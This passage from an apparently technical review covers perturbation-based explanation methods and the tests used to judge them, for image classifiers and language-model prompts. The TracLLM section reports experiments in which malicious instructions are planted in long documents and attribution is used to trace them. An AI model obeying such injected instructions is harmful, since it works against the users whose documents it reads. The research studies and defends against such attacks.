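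An earlier proposal, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), keeps the simple fillings but gives odd-looking images less influence. It multiplies each output by an estimate of how closely the masked image resembles the training data. This also changes what the scores measure, because a group now gets credit for making the image look normal. If hiding the group makes the image look stranger, the product falls even when the network's output stays the same.

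Some networks can skip hidden inputs instead of filling them in. A Vision Transformer can process only the visible patches, and Blücher and colleagues found that its outputs then resembled those it gave when diffusion inpainting filled the hidden ones. This approach adds no outside content and needs no retraining, but built-in support for missing inputs isn't always reliable. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a tree-based model that accepts missing values directly, became more biased on two medical datasets when they used that feature.

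## Whether the same doubts apply to language model prompts

The scores for a language model prompt still depend on how its parts are grouped and hidden, even though text already comes divided into words, sentences and paragraphs, and parts of it can simply be deleted. Most image networks need something in place of a hidden region, but a language model accepts even an empty prompt. Text generation also adds a new source of error, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

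### What to hide and what to explain

A group in a prompt can be a token, a word, a sentence, an instruction or a passage that search software has retrieved. Deleting one can make the rest unclear. In "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the first with her husband", deleting the first sentence leaves it unclear who "she" is. Deletion can also change the meaning without breaking the grammar. If a prompt lists a patient's symptoms, leaving out "fever" may suggest that the patient doesn't have one.

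Researchers can also replace the hidden text. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) replace hidden sentences with a marker that normally ends a text. One method they test fills the gaps with words predicted by a second language model, much as inpainting fills in missing parts of an image.

Some parts of a prompt are hard to hide. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where hiding one piece at a time assigned 92% of the credit to the user's question. The model had nothing to answer without a question, so this score is correct but is little help in identifying which evidence mattered. Researchers often keep the question visible and hide only the supporting text, so their scores can't measure the effect of the question's wording.

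The phrase tests on BERT and LLaMA explained a single number, how positive a film review was. A generated answer is a sequence of tokens, so someone has to choose a number to represent it:

- Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use the probability that the model would generate the original answer again.
- Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, generate a new answer and measure its similarity to the original.
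- Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, explain single tokens of the answer, such as a name or a year.

The scale used to measure the model's output also matters. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.8, hiding either of two passages halves it, and hiding both leaves 0.2. In probabilities, the separate drops add up to 0.8 but the joint drop is only 0.6, so the passages interact. If the drops are measured in log probabilities instead, the separate drops add up to exactly the joint drop, and the passages don't interact. Whether regrouping can change the scores may therefore depend on the scale.

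### When the same prompt gets different answers

Naudot and colleagues used prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. Each of the 4 to 10 symptoms in a prompt was a group, and the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. They queried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with all the symptoms and then with subsets, and used a second program to measure how close in meaning each later answer was to the first. Such a program may rate two answers as close if they name different diseases in similar sentences.

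Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one set of symptoms can produce several answers. The Shapley formula assumes a fixed output for each set. With two symptoms, a and b, the scores are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12[v(a)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(a,b)-v(b)]$$

$$\phi_b=\tfrac12[v(b)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(a,b)-v(a)]$$

The output for a alone, $v(a)$, is added once and subtracted once in the total, so it cancels only if both values are the same. Suppose the software queries the model afresh each time and gets 0.8 for the first $v(a)$ and 0.6 for the second. If the other outputs are always 0.2 with no symptoms, 0.5 with b alone and 1 with both, the scores for a and b are 0.55 and 0.35, which add up to 0.9 instead of 0.8.

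*Caching*, which stores the first result for each set and reuses it, fixes the total and reduces the number of queries for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024. But each score is just as noisy as before, because the formula for one symptom uses each of the 1,024 sets exactly once even without caching. Caching only makes the errors in different scores cancel when the scores are added. Naudot and colleagues warn that it can also make the model seem less random than it is.

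Generating several answers per set and averaging the results reduces the noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't make the scores add up, since each fresh average still differs a little. Averaging and caching work well together. Ten answers per set, with the average cached, take the same 10,240 queries as the uncached method and cut the noise by a factor of about three.

Naudot and colleagues also prove that a symptom gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the output. This holds only for the observed outputs. Even with caching, a symptom that has no effect on the model's probabilities can get a nonzero score, because two random answers will usually differ.

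They also tested two shortcuts. Leave-one-out hides one symptom at a time and needs only 11 queries for ten symptoms. A sliding window hides only symptoms that are close together in the list and averages each symptom's scores over the windows that contain it. With a window of three, this takes at most 64 queries. In the four-unit example from earlier, a window of two gives scores of 6, 6, 9 and 5, which add up to 26 although the output is only 17. Units a, b and c play identical roles, but c scores higher because it shares a window with d.

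In the experiments, cached scores were consistently close to the uncached Shapley values, leave-one-out scores varied most with the number of symptoms, and window scores fell in between. Running time grew exponentially for the cached and uncached Shapley methods and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window. However, the uncached values used as the standard were themselves noisy, so a second run of the same method would not have matched them perfectly either.

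Measuring the probability of a fixed answer avoids this noise, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial models may not have.

### Passages that repeat each other

Long prompts often contain the same fact more than once. If two passages both give the date a user wants, they form an OR interaction, because either one is enough. Two passages that the model has to combine form an AND interaction. If the effect is 1 in both cases, the scores are:

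| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one passage at a time | 0 each | 1 each |
| Show one passage at a time | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Hide both as one group | 1 | 1 |

Hiding one passage at a time makes repeated evidence look unimportant, and showing one passage at a time does the same to evidence that works only in combination. Shapley values avoid both mistakes, but they don't show whether a passage's evidence is repeated elsewhere or works only in combination with other passages.

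Sengupta and colleagues make the first problem precise. They score a piece of context $C_i$ by

$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus i})$$

The method, called RISE, scores each piece of the prompt by the information it carries about the model's next token, $\hat T$, beyond what the other pieces carry. It then divides each score by the total. It is unrelated to the RISE of Petsiuk and colleagues.

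If two pieces of a prompt are exact copies, both provably score zero. This result assumes that the information involved is known exactly, not estimated from a limited number of prompts. The pair can still matter, because when the same formula scores the two copies as one group, they carry all the information that a single copy would carry by itself.

Sengupta and colleagues see this as an advantage, since repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But their formula doesn't match their own example, in which two people give a traveller the same directions. Sengupta and colleagues say an explanation should give the first person the credit and the second almost none, while the formula credits neither. The formula also measures information across many prompts, so it can't by itself explain a particular answer.

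The experiments add little support. On 20 examples with repeated or paraphrased text, rankings from their method had a stability of 0.31, versus 0.81 for hiding pieces. They argue that lower stability is expected when a method moves credit away from copies. But on their measure of how much credit is misplaced among copies, their method scored 0.50, worse than the 0.29 of a simple method based on the model's attention. In a second test on GPT-2, their method gave the same results as hiding one piece at a time.

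### Searching a long context in blocks

Scoring every passage in a prompt of 10,000 words is slow. TracLLM speeds this up by starting with large blocks and dividing only the ones that matter:

1. The software repeatedly halves the context until there are more blocks than the number of passages the user wants to find.
2. It scores the blocks, for example with Shapley values.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring blocks, one for each passage wanted, and discards the rest.
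4. It halves the remaining blocks and scores them again, until each contains a single passage.

To find five passages among 200, the method starts with eight blocks of 25 passages and finishes after six rounds, with at most ten blocks in each round.

Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds every relevant passage under three conditions:

- The model gives the original answer exactly when *all* the relevant passages are visible, or exactly when *at least one* is.
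- The user searches for at least as many passages as there are relevant ones.
- The scores are exact Shapley values, with an output of 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 otherwise.

A block without relevant passages then never changes the output, so it scores zero. A block with a relevant passage scores above zero, because in some orders adding it completes the set of relevant passages or supplies the first one. There can't be more of these blocks than there are relevant passages, so the search keeps all of these blocks.

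This covers passages that matter only together, even if they start in different blocks, but not passages whose effects cancel out. If one passage raises the probability of the answer by 0.4 and its neighbour lowers it by 0.4, their block can score zero and the search may discard both.

The guarantee can also fail without any cancelling. Suppose the answer is "Alice is taller than Charlie", and three passages matter. The first says that Alice is taller than Bob, the second says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the third gives the answer directly. If the second and third share a block, that block is enough by itself. The block with the first passage then scores exactly zero, although that passage would count if the other two were in separate blocks. So the choice of groups can determine which passages the search examines individually.

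Wang and colleagues estimate Shapley values from 20 random orders. If the answer needs five passages in five different blocks, those orders miss the contribution of any given block about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues also average only the largest fifth of each block's contributions. With five copies of a passage, each copy comes first in a fifth of all orders, so averaging this way raises its score from 0.2 to about 1. In one test, it raised both precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90. But the result is no longer a Shapley value, and a passage that usually works against the answer can get a positive score.

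In the main test, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into long documents and checked whether each method could find it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of documents. Precision is the share of selected passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method selected. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does but gives all masks equal weight.

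| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Show one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

TracLLM matched the more thorough Shapley estimate in about a fifth of the time. But showing the model one passage at a time did equally well in four seconds, because each copy of the instruction was enough on its own to produce the answer. TracLLM also combines its Shapley scores with scores from that simple method, so the result doesn't show how much the block search contributed.

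TracLLM's search was more useful when two inserted texts worked only together. One contained Bob's favourite phrase, and the other contained an instruction to output it. With GPT-4o mini, TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for showing the model one passage at a time.

These tests have a clear advantage over most of the image studies because the researchers knew which text had caused the answer. With three copies of the instruction, removing the five passages that TracLLM selected lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. Ordinary answers may draw on weaker evidence spread over more passages. For answers to real questions, GPT-4o mini classified 77% of TracLLM's top passages as supporting the answer, but a passage can support an answer without having influenced it.

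Wang and colleagues also varied the text units. Precision was 0.84 with 100-word passages, 0.57 with paragraphs and 0.72 with sentences. These figures are hard to compare because changing the units changes how many of them count as malicious. Removing the selected text cut the success rate from 77% to between 1% and 4% for all three types of unit.

### Sentence scores and token scores

One can score a sentence by hiding all of it or by combining the scores of its tokens, and the two results can differ widely. In the four-unit example, hiding a, b or c alone lowers the output by 12, so the three drops add up to 36, but hiding all three together lowers it by only 12.

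Adding token scores can also rank sentences differently from averaging them. A 20-token sentence with one token scoring 1 and the rest 0 has a total of 1 and an average of 0.05. A five-token sentence in which every token scores 0.1 has a total of 0.5 and an average of 0.1.

Walker and Ewetz average token scores for some methods and hide whole sentences for others. Their main concern is that a model often writes out intermediate steps, so a prompt sentence can affect the answer through something the model wrote earlier. They estimate the share $A_{t,j}$ of each generated sentence $t$ that comes directly from an earlier sentence $j$. The total influence of prompt sentence $p$ is then

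$$a_t(p)=A_{t,p}+\sum_i A_{t,i}\,a_i(p)$$

where $i$ runs over the sentences generated before $t$. Suppose an answer depends 30% on prompt sentence B and 70% on an intermediate result, which depends entirely on sentence A. Counting only direct influence gives A nothing, while the formula gives A 70% and B 30%.

The method sets negative influences to zero, so it can't show that a sentence worked against the answer. It also makes each sentence's shares add up to 1, so it divides all the credit among the prompt sentences even if the model mostly relied on knowledge from its training.

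Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured how many of the relevant sentences got a roughly equal share of the credit. When they explained Llama 3 8B by hiding sentences, including indirect influence raised this figure from 0.26 to 0.44. But a model may not rely equally on every relevant sentence, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean a more accurate explanation. Including indirect influence also improved the results in all 120 comparisons on deletion tests, though sometimes by only 0.001.

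Their results don't settle whether hiding sentences is better than averaging tokens. On the maths problems, hiding sentences scored 0.44 on Llama 3 8B, against 0.15 for averaged integrated gradients, but on the 3B model it scored 0.42 against 0.64. Hiding sentences did better on the deletion tests, but those tests hid sentences in the same way. The two approaches differed in how they computed the scores as well as in the grouping.

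Xiao and colleagues argue that sentence scores are often too coarse. If a model recommends a drug because it reduces migraines, while warning that it can damage the liver, the top-scoring sentence may support only one of these claims. Their method stores every token in the context together with a numerical representation of the words before it. For each token in the answer, it finds the context tokens with the most similar preceding words and computes exact Shapley values for how well they predict the answer token. It then adds up these values to score a sentence.

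These values describe the lookup procedure, not the language model, which never processes a prompt with parts hidden. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. The method can therefore trace a copied name or number, but it can't attribute the answer's language to an instruction such as "answer in French".

The method traces keywords accurately. On one dataset with hand-labelled sources, it found the right passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test ContextCite, their main sentence-level rival, on either dataset with labelled keywords. When they removed the top sentences from news articles, the log-probability of the model's summary fell by 1.38 with ContextCite, using 64 masks, and by 1.01 with their method, so ContextCite found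 more influential sentences. They note that ContextCite directly optimizes this measure, but this is also the test that involves the language model's response to missing text.

### Small models and larger ones

Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by current standards. Sengupta and colleagues used GPT-2 and an unnamed open model. Xiao and colleagues used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and Walker and Ewetz used models with 3 to 8 billion, plus one check at 14 billion. Naudot and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 mini.

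Wang and colleagues offer the best comparison of model sizes. With three inserted instructions, TracLLM's precision was 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 on the 70B version, and its recall was 0.86 and 0.88, respectively. Size made little difference in this test, but a short, explicit instruction is much easier to trace than the evidence behind an ordinary answer.

A larger model may also be able to answer without the context. Hiding every passage would then barely change the output, even if the model had used one of them when it was available. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how likely the answer is with no context. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to test, because each masked prompt can lead to a different chain of reasoning and, as Naudot and colleagues note, each query takes more computation. This makes it harder to run the repeated generations needed to separate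 a passage's effect from chance.

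## How to check that an explanation reflects the model

Deletion, insertion and SRG test an explanation by hiding parts of the input, and LIME, SHAP and RISE also hide parts of the input to produce their explanations. If a test hides the same groups in the same way as the explanation method did, a good result may show only that the two rest on the same assumptions.

### Tests that share the explanation's assumptions

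A measure called *infidelity* makes the problem easy to see. It adds up the scores of the hidden groups, treats the sum as a prediction of how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many random masks. If $H$ is the set of hidden groups and $N$ is the set of all groups, then

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in H}\phi_i-\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus H)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

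Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores with the lowest infidelity come from a least-squares fit to the same random changes that the test uses. LIME computes nearly the same fit, but doesn't require the surrogate to match the output on the full input exactly.

In the four-unit example, a, b and c together add 12 to the output and d adds 5. The table compares three sets of scores under two kinds of test mask.

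| Scores | a, b and c (each) | d | Infidelity, fair-coin masks | Infidelity, one unit hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to fair-coin masks | 5.4 | 7.4 | 16.2 | 34.1 |
| Drop when each unit is hidden alone | 12 | 5 | 126 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 5 | 30 | 48 |

Each of the first two sets of scores has the lowest infidelity on the masks that produced it, but not on the others. The set that does best under fair-coin masks gives d a score of 7.4, although hiding d always lowers the output by exactly 5. Low infidelity shows that the scores predict the output well for one kind of mask, which is useful only if those masks suit the user's question.

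Similarly, Blücher and colleagues' Shapley values had a higher SRG when the test filled hidden inputs with the same inpainting method used to compute the values. Reusing the explanation's groups in the test causes a different problem. If a and d form one group, a test that always hides them together can't show that the network uses them separately.

### Sharp outlines and plausible pictures

The outlines in a LIME explanation come from the segmentation. Even if SAM's regions were scored at random, the top region would usually have the crisp outline of an object, so a sharp dog shape is not evidence that the network recognized a dog.

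The position of the highlight isn't good evidence either. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows this with a linear model that classifies handwritten digits. In such a model, each pixel contributes its value times its weight, so the correct explanation is known. At first, the highest-scoring pixel was inside the box around the digit in every image. Wang and Wang then changed the weights for the top left corner by the same amount for all ten digits. Every digit's output rose equally, so the classifications and the accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. But the corner now contributed the most, and the highest-scoring pixel was inside the box in none of the images. Someone who judged the explanations by their overlap with the digit would have rejected correct ones.

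Wang and Wang also made imperceptibly small changes to photographs that pushed an *untrained* VGG-16 towards the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 0.1% to 99.96%, compared with 72% for a trained VGG-16 on ordinary photographs. An explanation method that draws a neat outline around the object for both networks is probably wrong about the untrained one.

Deletion tests avoid human judgement, but the shape of the deleted region can affect their results. In another of Wang and Wang's experiments, deleting randomly scattered pixels initially lowered VGG-16's output faster than deleting the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, whose maps have large smooth regions. Scattered holes seem to disrupt the network more than one large hole. Deleting a random selection of Grad-CAM's top pixels worked better than either, which suggests that both the location of the pixels and their scattering matter. A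 deletion test that compares large objects with small fragments could therefore favour the fragments even if they are no more important.

### Networks with hand-set weights

If researchers know what a network uses, they can compare an explanation with the right answer. Designing the data isn't enough to know this, because a network can ignore relevant parts of its input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*AttributionLab*, 2023) trained a network on synthetic images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre, so an explanation that highlighted all the relevant objects would have been wrong about the network.

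Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. For each colour, with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\max\big(0,\ I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r=R$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other two. The result is 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of a colour raises that colour's probability and lowers the others, so the correct explanation is known down to the sign. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small conventional image network.

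They scored explanations with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it covers them). A method passed if its F1 reached a threshold. The results for LIME depended on the segmentation:

| Segmentation | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | pass | pass |
| Quickshift | pass | fail |
| Felzenszwalb | fail | fail |

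The network and the formula were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the groups. A group that covers part of a patch and part of the background spreads its score over both, which lowers precision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding better segmentations is a promising way to improve LIME.

However, the task suits SAM unusually well because the relevant regions are uniformly coloured patches with clear edges, and every pixel in a patch matters equally. The result could reverse with a hand-built network that responded only to corners, or to a texture spread over the background.

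The removal method mattered too. Simple occlusion and integrated gradients failed with black as the reference colour but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which colour the network treats as background.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check whether common tests that alter the input rank explanation methods similarly to F1. They then added connections that produced erratic outputs for any colour the network was not designed for, much as a trained network might respond to a strange masked image. The table gives the rank correlations with the F1 ranking.

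| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N hides random sets of pixels and checks how well each set's total score correlates with the change in the network's output. It was the most robust test, while the insertion test became almost useless. Even with a well-behaved network, the insertion test agreed only moderately with the known answer.

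### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids having to fill holes in images by using computer-generated ones. Its 50,500 images show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, the software redraws the bird without one, which leaves no grey patch or outline. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network. If the remaining parts fit several species, training treats all of those species as equally correct.

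The explanations get several scores between 0 and 1, which Hesse and colleagues combine into three main ones:

- *Correctness* compares the importance of each part according to the explanation with the drop in output when that part is removed.
- *Completeness* covers whether the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the answer, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
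- *Contrastivity* measures whether explanations for two species highlight the parts specific to each.

One of the completeness tests can give a wrong explanation a perfect score. It lists every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species and scores the explanation by its overlap with the best-matching set. Suppose the beak and tail together are sufficient, and so are the wings and feet. If the network uses the wings and feet, an explanation that marks the beak and tail still scores 1. Its correctness score should be low, though, because removing the beak would hardly change the output.

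The correctness score treats the network as if it processed each part separately, a limitation that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the prediction, removing just one of them changes nothing, so the "ground truth" importance of both is zero.

### How far do these results carry over?

A method that fails a synthetic test can't be relied on for every network, but it may still work on a particular hospital's scans. For example, a segmentation algorithm that struggles with flat patches might handle those scans well. Passing proves even less, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their hand-built networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they tested no transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

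The FunnyBirds networks are trained, which brings them closer to ordinary use, but the results still vary between networks. Computer Vision News (2023) reports that the ranking of explanation methods may change with the network. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a similar synthetic dataset for medical images, and results on it may be more relevant to radiology.

Planting a cue in ordinary data is a good compromise. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text in which researchers add words that reveal the label, confirm that the trained network relies on them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top. For images, researchers could plant a small stamp instead. This would have exposed the problem with SLIC in the document study if the stamp had been about as small as the printed codes. A small stamp wouldn't show whether the same explanation can find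 a cue spread over the whole image.

### Replacing the weights with random values

*Weight randomization*, a sanity check used in the tumour study, replaces the network's weights with random values. According to Sarpong and Commey, Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Some gradient-based methods failed the check because their maps stayed much the same even with random weights. In a related check, Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels.

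This check detects explanations that mostly reflect the input or the procedure. An edge detector would fail it, as would a method that always scored the largest group highest. But it can't detect a misleading partition, an unsuitable filling or a poor choice of masks, and Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. Their table of published results has no entries for LIME or SHAP's sampling version, and the RISE paper reports other tests.

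The tumour study showed that LIME easily passes this check even when its rankings are mostly noise. A result is informative only if repeated runs on the trained network agree much better with each other than with runs on the randomized network. The comparison should use the scores rather than the pictures, because the outlines will be identical for both networks.

Later research has found problems with the check. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) cites several studies in which the outcome depended on how researchers scaled the scores, in what order they randomized the layers, and how they measured similarity. A pass or fail therefore means little unless these details are known.

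### Hiding one patch after fine-tuning

A network's output may fall when a patch is hidden only because the network wasn't trained on images with blank patches. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove most of this problem with the *in-domain single-deletion score* (IDSDS). They fine-tune the network on photographs, half of which have one random patch set to zero. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, hide one at a time, and record how far the raw score for the correct class falls. The IDSDS is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random attributions average 0.

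The patches are in a regular grid because if the hidden region followed an object's outline, the network could learn during fine-tuning to recognize the object from the shape of the hole. Hesse and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen grid patch carries no information about the class, and they warn against using segmentation masks instead. The test therefore can't use object-shaped groups directly, but it can score explanations built on such groups after they are converted to pixel scores.

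Fine-tuning hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on full images, which rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. Hiding the patch whose loss did the most damage left accuracy at 54.0% with fine-tuning and 41.9% without. The fine-tuned network's outputs were also much closer to the original's than VGG-16's were. Still, the test uses a slightly different network from the one a user wants explained.

The best general-purpose method tested on ResNet-50 had an IDSDS of only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanations, but the test suits such a network because hiding a patch has a simple effect when the output is nearly a sum over patches. BagNet-33 was also about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 after fine-tuning.

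The IDSDS detects explanations that rank single patches wrongly. It misses errors within a patch and anything that depends on several patches together. In the four-unit example, hiding a, b or c alone lowers the output by 12 and hiding d alone lowers it by 5, but the Shapley values rank d first. The rank correlation between the two is −1, the worst possible, although the Shapley values are exact. A method that hid the same 16 patches as the test, one at a time, would score a perfect 1, because the test would compare the method's scores with themselves.

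Evidence from small networks may not apply to larger ones. The IDSDS fell as ResNets became deeper, and it was lower for a Vision Transformer than for the older VGG-16. Settings tuned on synthetic images also may not suit real ones, because the best reference image for integrated gradients differed between ImageNet photographs and the synthetic birds.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining tests deal with unfamiliar inputs more thoroughly. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the researcher removes the highest-scoring parts of every image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the explanations found the important parts, accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019 and found that many popular explanation methods did no better than removing parts at random.

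In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that this result comes more from the test than from the explanations. ROAR assumes that an explanation should find everything useful for the task, but a network may use only some of it. Suppose that a husky can be identified from either the snow or its face, and the original network uses only the snow. A correct explanation picks out the snow, which is then removed. The new network learns to use the face instead, so accuracy stays high and ROAR rates the correct explanation as poor.

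Negative scores cause a further distortion, which Cai and colleagues call the *Sign issue*. A region can support the right class and still get a negative score because it supports another class even more. Suppose revealing a piece of cloth raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and for "parachute" by 2. If "kite" led "parachute" by 2 before, it now leads by 1, and the probability of "kite" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The cloth gets a score of −0.15, so ROAR leaves it in the image, where the new network can use it to recognize kites.

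Removing the parts with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, avoids this issue but not the problem of redundant cues. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring parts and remove the rest, so good explanations should preserve accuracy. In one example with 90% of each image removed, retraining on the kept parts gave more than 20% higher accuracy than ROAR, as expected if the explanations had found useful evidence.

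They also reduce the computation by fine-tuning only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. Fine-tuning keeps the test closer to the original network, but the frozen layers still process images unlike those they were trained on.

Retraining tests detect explanations that miss the information a network needs for the task. Even the improved versions can fail to show that the original network used something else, because the new network can learn from whatever is left. They also measure averages over a dataset, so they can't confirm the explanation of a single scan. Object-shaped groups need particular care because, if every image keeps only a bird-shaped region, a new network could learn to classify the silhouette even if the scores of all the pixels inside it were wrong.

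### Choosing the settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how much a researcher could favour one explanation method by choosing the settings of a deletion test after seeing the results. They varied the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaced them, and whether to rescale the scores, which gave 18 combinations of common settings. They looked for the combination that most favoured each of three methods: LRP (which traces the output back through the layers), Saliency (a simple gradient method), and KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP).

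The table shows the results for small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Usual settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for Saliency | Settings chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Each method can win, and a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to doubt the result. Some of the margins are narrow. The manipulation also didn't always work, since Saliency won all four comparisons on ImageNet photographs.

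As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the *Mean Resilience Rank*, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. Zero is the best possible value. On ImageNet, Saliency came last with 0.41, against 0.26 for LRP and 0.33 for KernelSHAP, so its four wins were not typical. Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14) and KernelSHAP 0.31 (standard deviation 0.31), so these averages don't show that LRP is better.

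Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it requires many more queries, and someone still has to choose the settings. The ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. More seriously, averaging can't remove a bias common to all the settings. If every filling produces images that confuse the network, the average rank will reflect that confusion too. Switching to SRG reduces disagreement among some fillings but, as *Back to the Baseline* found, not among all of them.

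### A procedure for checking one explanation

No single test covers every way an explanation can fail, but a user can combine several quick checks. It helps to write down the question, the groups of inputs and the settings before looking at results.

1. Repeat the explanation with new random masks and compute a confidence interval for each score. If the intervals are narrow and far apart, the ranking is reproducible with these settings. If they overlap heavily, the order of those groups means nothing yet.
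2. Increase the number of masks, then change the chance of showing each group, for example from 0.5 to 0.9. Scores that shift with the number of masks haven't settled. If they have settled but shift with the chance of showing a group, the network combines groups, and one score per group can't fully describe what it does.
3. Change the partition, and include random groups as a control. If the same area stays important under several partitions, its importance probably doesn't come from one set of boundaries. If it doesn't, the score describes one way of dividing the input.
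4. Change the removal method, using at least a flat colour, a blur and realistic content. A region that matters with all three is unlikely to owe its score to one strange filling. If the sign flips, the user can only claim an effect relative to a particular filling, such as "compared with black".
5. Predict the network's outputs on masks that played no part in computing the scores, including masks made from another partition. Accurate predictions justify using the scores to anticipate the effect of similar changes. They don't show how the network computes its output.
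6. Replace the network's weights with random values and compare the scores. If they hardly change, the explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned and should be discarded. If they change a lot, it has passed only a minimum requirement.

The third and fourth checks work best together, because how well a filling works depends on the groups it is used with. Testing every combination of three partitions and three fillings, with five runs of 1,000 masks each, takes 45,000 queries for one input. This is feasible for a small image classifier but may take a lot of compute for a large language model.

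Averaging explanations that disagree hides the disagreement, which may be the most useful result of the checks. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues also found that simple combinations of ten methods didn't always beat the best single explanation on small image classifiers. On ImageNet, hiding the 20 patches ranked most important left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 0.34 for the best single method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the simple combinations, where lower is better. Combining only a carefully selected subset of methods lowered accuracy to 0.30 to 0.32.

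### Random groups as a control

The control suggested for text boxes, which moves the boxes but keeps their number, sizes and shapes, can be adapted to other partitions. If the groups cover the whole image, a user can shift the segmentation sideways and wrap it around at the edge. Most groups then keep their size and shape but no longer match what is in the picture.

Suppose a user makes 19 shifted versions of a grouping and measures how well the original and each shifted version predict the network's outputs on the same set of unseen masks. If alignment with the picture made no difference, the original would come first about once in 20 tries. Coming first is therefore moderate evidence that the original grouping's boundaries matter to the network. It doesn't show that the network recognizes the objects inside them, because the network could be responding only to visible edges.

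If the original does no better than the shifted versions, its groups may still be easier to read, but the user has no evidence that they describe the network better.

### Predicting masks from another partition

Masks from another partition can leave a group only partly visible, so testing scores on them requires a rule for such groups. The rule might be that a group has an effect only when all of it is visible, or that each visible unit contributes an equal share of the group's score. The two rules can give very different results.

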